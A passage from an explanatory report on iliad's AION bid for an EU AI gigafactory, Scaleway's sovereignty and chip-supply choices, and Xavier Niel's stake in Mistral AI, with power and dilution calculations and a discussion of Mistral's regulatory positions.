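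Bids were first due on 12 November, but the Commission moved the date to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. It also cancelled everything bidders had uploaded, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). As of early December 2026, AION is a declared candidate with two months left to file and does not appear to have announced a submission.

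AION's closest rival may be another French bid. ÆTHER, a consortium of European companies, is in advanced talks about two campuses near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). EuroHPC JU expects the seven sites to be in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), which leaves room for only one in France. Some of AION's allies also support other bids. Bull is backing a Czech bid in the same group, according to Boero's *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA* (2026). Nokia has joined four other companies in a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

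Permits could also be a problem. A winner must open within 18 months of signing its contract. If AION signed in mid-2027, it would have until the end of 2028, but a permit that took two and a half years from August 2026 would not arrive until February 2029. AION would need a site with permits well under way, or an existing building for the first phase, which needs far less power than the finished site.

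### Can 200 megawatts run 288,000 H100s?

Dividing AION's power by its computing capacity gives:

200,000,000 watts ÷ 288,000 = 694 watts for each H100-equivalent

The type of H100 in Nabuchodonosor is rated at up to 700 watts. The processors, network, storage and cooling also need electricity, so AION couldn't run 288,000 actual H100s on 200 megawatts. If the 200 megawatts had to cover cooling, and the site were as efficient as DC5, only about 600 watts per H100 would remain for the computers.

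The claim can still hold, because an H100-equivalent measures performance. A newer chip that does three times the work of an H100 and draws 1,400 watts would count as three H100s at about 467 watts each. EuroHPC expects bidders to use the latest chips for this reason.

| | Power | H100-equivalents | Watts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AION, 2025 proposal | 200 MW | 288,000 | 694 |
| EuroHPC, medium site, first phase | 15–30 MW | 25,000 | 600–1,200 |
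| EuroHPC, medium site, expanded | 120 MW | 75,000 | 1,600 |
| EuroHPC, large site, expanded | 150 MW | 100,000 | 1,500 |

AION's figure is near the low end of what EuroHPC JU considers realistic for the first phase, and less than half of its ratio for finished sites. The requirements for finished sites are minimums for a building's power supply and probably include a reserve, so they don't disprove AION's number. But at 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent, 200 megawatts would support about 167,000. The headline figure is possible with very efficient chips, but it leaves little margin.

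### How sovereign is it?

Scaleway's main selling point against its American competitors is that it is European. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad. They can therefore demand data that Amazon holds in a French data centre. Scaleway has a French parent company and promises customers that their data is safe from "extraterritorial access". This is a practical advantage for a company like Airbus, which competes with American manufacturers and works for European armed forces.

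When AION presented its partners, Reynaud said that Europe can't depend on infrastructure "designed, financed and operated elsewhere". Iliad can finance and operate the infrastructure, but Nvidia designs its GPUs in California. AION still promises "complete control over the AI value chain", starting with hardware. In the same announcement, Bull's chief executive spoke more carefully of a "mostly European" supply chain.

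In 2024, Manac'h gave The Next Platform a practical reason for staying with Nvidia. If the GPUs, network cards and switches came from three companies and something broke, he said, "the finger pointing is going to be a nightmare". Nvidia paid for the article, but the argument is sound for a small provider whose customers lose money whenever training stops.

Scaleway has since responded by offering more choice. Its Swedish machine will combine AMD's GPUs and open-source software with servers from Giga Computing and a network from HPE, and Bull will assemble and maintain it. This is close to the mixture of suppliers that Manac'h wanted to avoid. It gives Scaleway some bargaining power with Nvidia and a second source of GPUs if one company runs short. It would not help much if the US restricted exports, since AMD is American too. Chips already installed would keep working, so a restriction would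 affect Scaleway mainly when it needed to add or replace them.

The EU has accepted the same compromise. EuroHPC JU requires each gigafactory to have a coordinator under European control, to keep its operating data in the EU and to introduce European software within four years of opening. It only encourages bidders to make plans for European chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the winning bidders, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

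The rules also exempt large customers from the sovereignty conditions that apply to the gigafactory itself. An American cloud company could rent part of a site and sell services from it, although the operator would still have to screen the users. A consortium that has to raise about nine-tenths of its money privately may well want such a tenant.

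## What does Niel's early investment in Mistral AI amount to?

Niel owns an undisclosed share of Mistral. He bought it in June 2023, when the company was a month old and had no product. On paper, each euro he put in is probably worth more than thirty today. But he doesn't appear to have much say in how Mistral is run, and the company now competes with his group's cloud business.

### From a two-page proposal to a company

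In the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve pitched Niel a two-page outline for an AI nonprofit backed by the French state. Samuelian-Werve runs Alan, a French health insurer that Niel had backed, and he feared that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. He then joined Arthur Mensch, from Google's DeepMind, and two Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The group dropped the nonprofit idea, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive*.

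Mensch, Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral as an ordinary company. Samuelian-Werve, his Alan co-founder Charles Gorintin and Cédric O, a former minister under Macron, became advisers and major shareholders. Alan also invested, so if Niel still holds shares in the insurer, he also has a small indirect interest in Mistral. A year after the pitch, Niel did fund a nonprofit AI lab, Kyutai, but with private donors instead of the state. Fortune does not connect Kyutai to the pitch, so this may be a coincidence.

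In June 2023 Mistral raised €105 million in its seed round, a startup's first sale of shares to outside investors. The company had about 12 people, and the round was the largest of its kind yet recorded in Europe (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*). The American venture firm Lightspeed led the round, and SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* lists eight other investment firms and three individuals: Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, who presented Kyutai together five months later.

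Niel's part in this was probably modest. Samuelian-Werve persuaded Lightspeed to lead the round, and he takes credit for bringing in a "large majority" of Mistral's backers. Niel described Samuelian-Werve as the driving force behind Mistral's early commercial strategy. Niel told Fortune that the French are strong in technology "but not always very good at selling".

### How much does Niel own?

It is also unclear whether Niel bought more shares later. The deal database MergerLinks (2023) lists Schmidt but not Niel for the December 2023 round. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) names 17 existing investors who joined the September 2026 round alongside its leaders, including Schmidt's family investment firm, Hillspire, but not Niel. Companies often leave small investors out of such lists, so he may have taken part without being named. He may also have sold some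 of his shares.

Niel's fund, Kima Ventures, may also have invested in Mistral. Fortune calls the fund's managing partner, Jean de La Rochebrochard, a Mistral investor, but he could have invested personally or through the fund.

ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, made the largest known outside investment in Mistral, far larger than Niel's. It put in €1.3 billion in September 2025 and became the main shareholder with 11%, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025).

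### What €1 million would have become

Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2026), lists all five of the company's funding rounds. In each round, Mistral issues new shares, so an investor who buys none is diluted and owns a smaller percentage of a more valuable company.

To calculate it, one has to know whether a valuation includes the money just raised. If it does, it is called post-money, and the new investors' share is simply the amount raised divided by the valuation. In December 2023, for example, Mistral raised €385 million at €2 billion post-money, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI’s €385 Million Series A Funding* (2023). The new shares therefore made up:

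385 ÷ 2,000 = 19.25% of the company

Everyone who held shares before the round kept 80.75% of their previous percentage.

The table follows an imaginary investor who put in €1 million at the seed round and never bought or sold again. It is not an estimate of Niel's holding. It gives ranges because Tech.eu's *FantAstIque! French start-up Mistral AI raises a €105 million Seed round* (2023) gives a seed valuation of €240 million but doesn't specify whether that includes the €105 million raised. If it does, €1 million bought 1/240 of Mistral. If it doesn't, the company was worth €345 million after the round, and €1 million bought 1/345.

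| Round | Raised | Valuation | Includes the new money? | Investor's share | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105m | €240m | Unclear | 0.29–0.42% | €1m |
| December 2023 | €385m | €2bn | Yes | 0.23–0.34% | €4.7–6.7m |
| June 2024 | €600m | €5.8bn | Assumed | 0.21–0.30% | €12–17m |
| September 2025 | €1.7bn | €11.7bn | Yes | 0.18–0.26% | €21–30m |
| September 2026 | €3bn | About €21bn | Yes | 0.15–0.22% | €32–46m |

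The investor's percentage stake has shrunk by almost half, but it is worth 32 to 46 times the original investment. The lower figure may be more likely, because the higher one implies that Mistral's founders sold 44% of their company in its first month.

The calculation leaves out shares that Mistral issues to its staff, which would dilute the investor further. It also treats all the money raised as payment for new shares, although part of the 2024 round was debt. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) notes that Mistral hasn't said whether existing shareholders sold shares in the latest round. If they did, less than €3 billion went to the company and the dilution was smaller than calculated.

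FW.MEDIA also points out that the headline valuation overstates the past year's gain. The valuation rose by about 80%, but €3 billion of the new figure is cash that investors had just paid in. The existing shares gained about 54%.

As an illustration, if Niel supplied a tenth of the seed round, or €10.5 million, he would now own between 1.6% and 2.3% of Mistral, worth roughly €340 million to €490 million. His holding company NJJ has assets of €15.35 billion, mostly in telecoms and not counting iliad, according to *Free n'est pas tout* (Raby, 2026). Even on this generous assumption, his Mistral stake would be a small part of his fortune, though a very good investment.

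Niel's stake would also be hard to turn into cash. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that the company was not discussing a stock-market listing. Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that he expected annual recurring revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2026, so investors are valuing the company at about 24 times that revenue. Sales have grown quickly from little more than $30 million in 2024, by one estimate that SiliconANGLE (2025) cited. But Anthropic's valuation was nearly 40 times Mistral's, and a company that far behind has to keep raising money to train competitive models, which dilutes shareholders who don't invest more.

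### Niel's other AI companies

Mistral is one of several AI companies in which Niel has a stake. *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe's tech savior* (Walt, 2025) lists Hugging Face, Poolside and H among Kima's prized investments, and Niel has also invested in Gradium, the speech company that came out of Kyutai. Poolside and Mistral both develop models for writing software, so he has backed competitors. That is normal for a fund like Kima, which invests about €15 million a year in more than 120 startups, or roughly €125,000 each. A cheque of that size in Mistral's seed round would be worth €4 million to €6 million today. Investments this small give Niel early access to many founders but no control over their companies.

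### Business with Free and Scaleway

Niel's group has commercial ties with Mistral that don't depend on his shares. In February 2025, Free began offering its mobile subscribers Le Chat Pro, the paid version of Mistral's chatbot, initially at no extra cost. The offer let Free advertise something its competitors lacked and helped Mistral reach people who might never have looked for a French alternative to ChatGPT. The price Free pays Mistral does not appear to be public.

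Niel is probably not using iliad to prop up his investment in Mistral, because he would bear most of the cost himself. Walt reported that he has owned 96% of iliad since taking it private in 2021. If Free overpaid Mistral by €1, Niel would bear about 96 cents of the cost, while even a 2% stake in Mistral would entitle him to only two cents of its gain. Higher sales might also lift Mistral's valuation, but Free has a simpler reason for the offer if it helps keep subscribers.

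Scaleway sells access to Mistral's models on its own machines. This suits both companies, since Scaleway needs well-known models to attract customers and Mistral gets another sales channel in Europe. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Mistral also sells through the big American cloud providers.

### Mistral builds its own computers

Mistral never relied on Scaleway alone. From 2023 it also rented GPUs from CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in AI. When Mistral released Mixtral that December, it thanked the CoreWeave and Scaleway teams for technical support during training, so Scaleway's advertising about the model is incomplete.

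In June 2025 Mistral announced Mistral Compute, a cloud service with its own Nvidia chips. Nvidia said the first phase would have 18,000 of its Grace Blackwell chips. Scaleway's whole fleet at the time was nearly 5,000 GPUs, many of them older. Mistral has since borrowed $830 million from seven banks to pay for computing, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. It is building data centres for its own models and for paying customers, so it competes directly with Scaleway. It also bought Koyeb, the cloud startup from Station F, whose founders had worked at Scaleway.

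The largest customer so far is an American company, Microsoft. In July 2026 it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, Landauro and Howcroft reported. Scaleway has announced no comparable deal. Mistral and Scaleway also sell to some of the same European businesses. Airbus chose Scaleway to host sensitive applications, and Mistral names it as a customer, along with ASML and HSBC. For now Airbus can buy models from Mistral and hosting from Scaleway, but Mistral Compute lets it buy both from Mistral.

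Mistral is also a partner in a planned 1.4-gigawatt AI campus near Paris, with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an AI investment fund from Abu Dhabi. The campus's planned capacity is seven times that of the 200-megawatt site that AION, iliad's consortium, proposed to the EU in 2025. Mistral has no announced role in AION. Both projects need grid connections, chips and large customers in the same region, and Mistral has good reason to meet its own computing needs at the one it partly controls.

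### Mistral's views on regulation

Mistral was among the companies that objected most loudly to the EU's AI Act during the late 2023 negotiations. Mensch compared a language model to a programming language, which people can use to build harmless or dangerous products. He wanted the law to apply to the products, and argued that rules for the models themselves would favour large companies that could afford to comply.

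Supporters of such rules replied that a hospital or a bank can't inspect how a developer trained a model, let alone fix it, so a law that covered only the product would put the duty on the party least able to fulfil it. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the file, said that Mistral was defending its business and not the public interest. The criticism grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released a flagship model without open weights. Some members of the European Parliament felt they had made concessions to a European champion that was about to partner with a large American company.

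Breton had a point about motive, but a company can argue for its own interests and still be right. The objection about hospitals and banks is harder to answer, because Mensch's comparison works for misuse by a customer but much less well for a fault that only the developer can find.

The final law did not meet Mistral's main demand. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with stricter duties for the most powerful models and some exemptions for open ones. In July 2025 Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these rules, and Mensch joined other chief executives in asking for a two-year pause in the law. At ai-PULSE in 2023, Niel had also argued against burdening newcomers, but Mensch's later statements are not evidence of Niel's views.

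In June 2026 Mensch accused American rivals of "marketing of fear". His suspicion is reasonable, because a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. But only tests of the model can show whether a particular warning is false. Mensch has a commercial interest too, because Mistral releases open weights, which it can't recall once people have downloaded them, and it would suffer if customers or governments came to see such releases as reckless.

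That same month, the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. If it acted for security reasons, then people who don't sell models also took the danger seriously. Mistral has used the decision to support a different warning, with Bergqvist telling Landauro and Howcroft that politics had already affected access to AI and that Europe needed its own provider. This is a good argument, and it also appeals to customers' fears.
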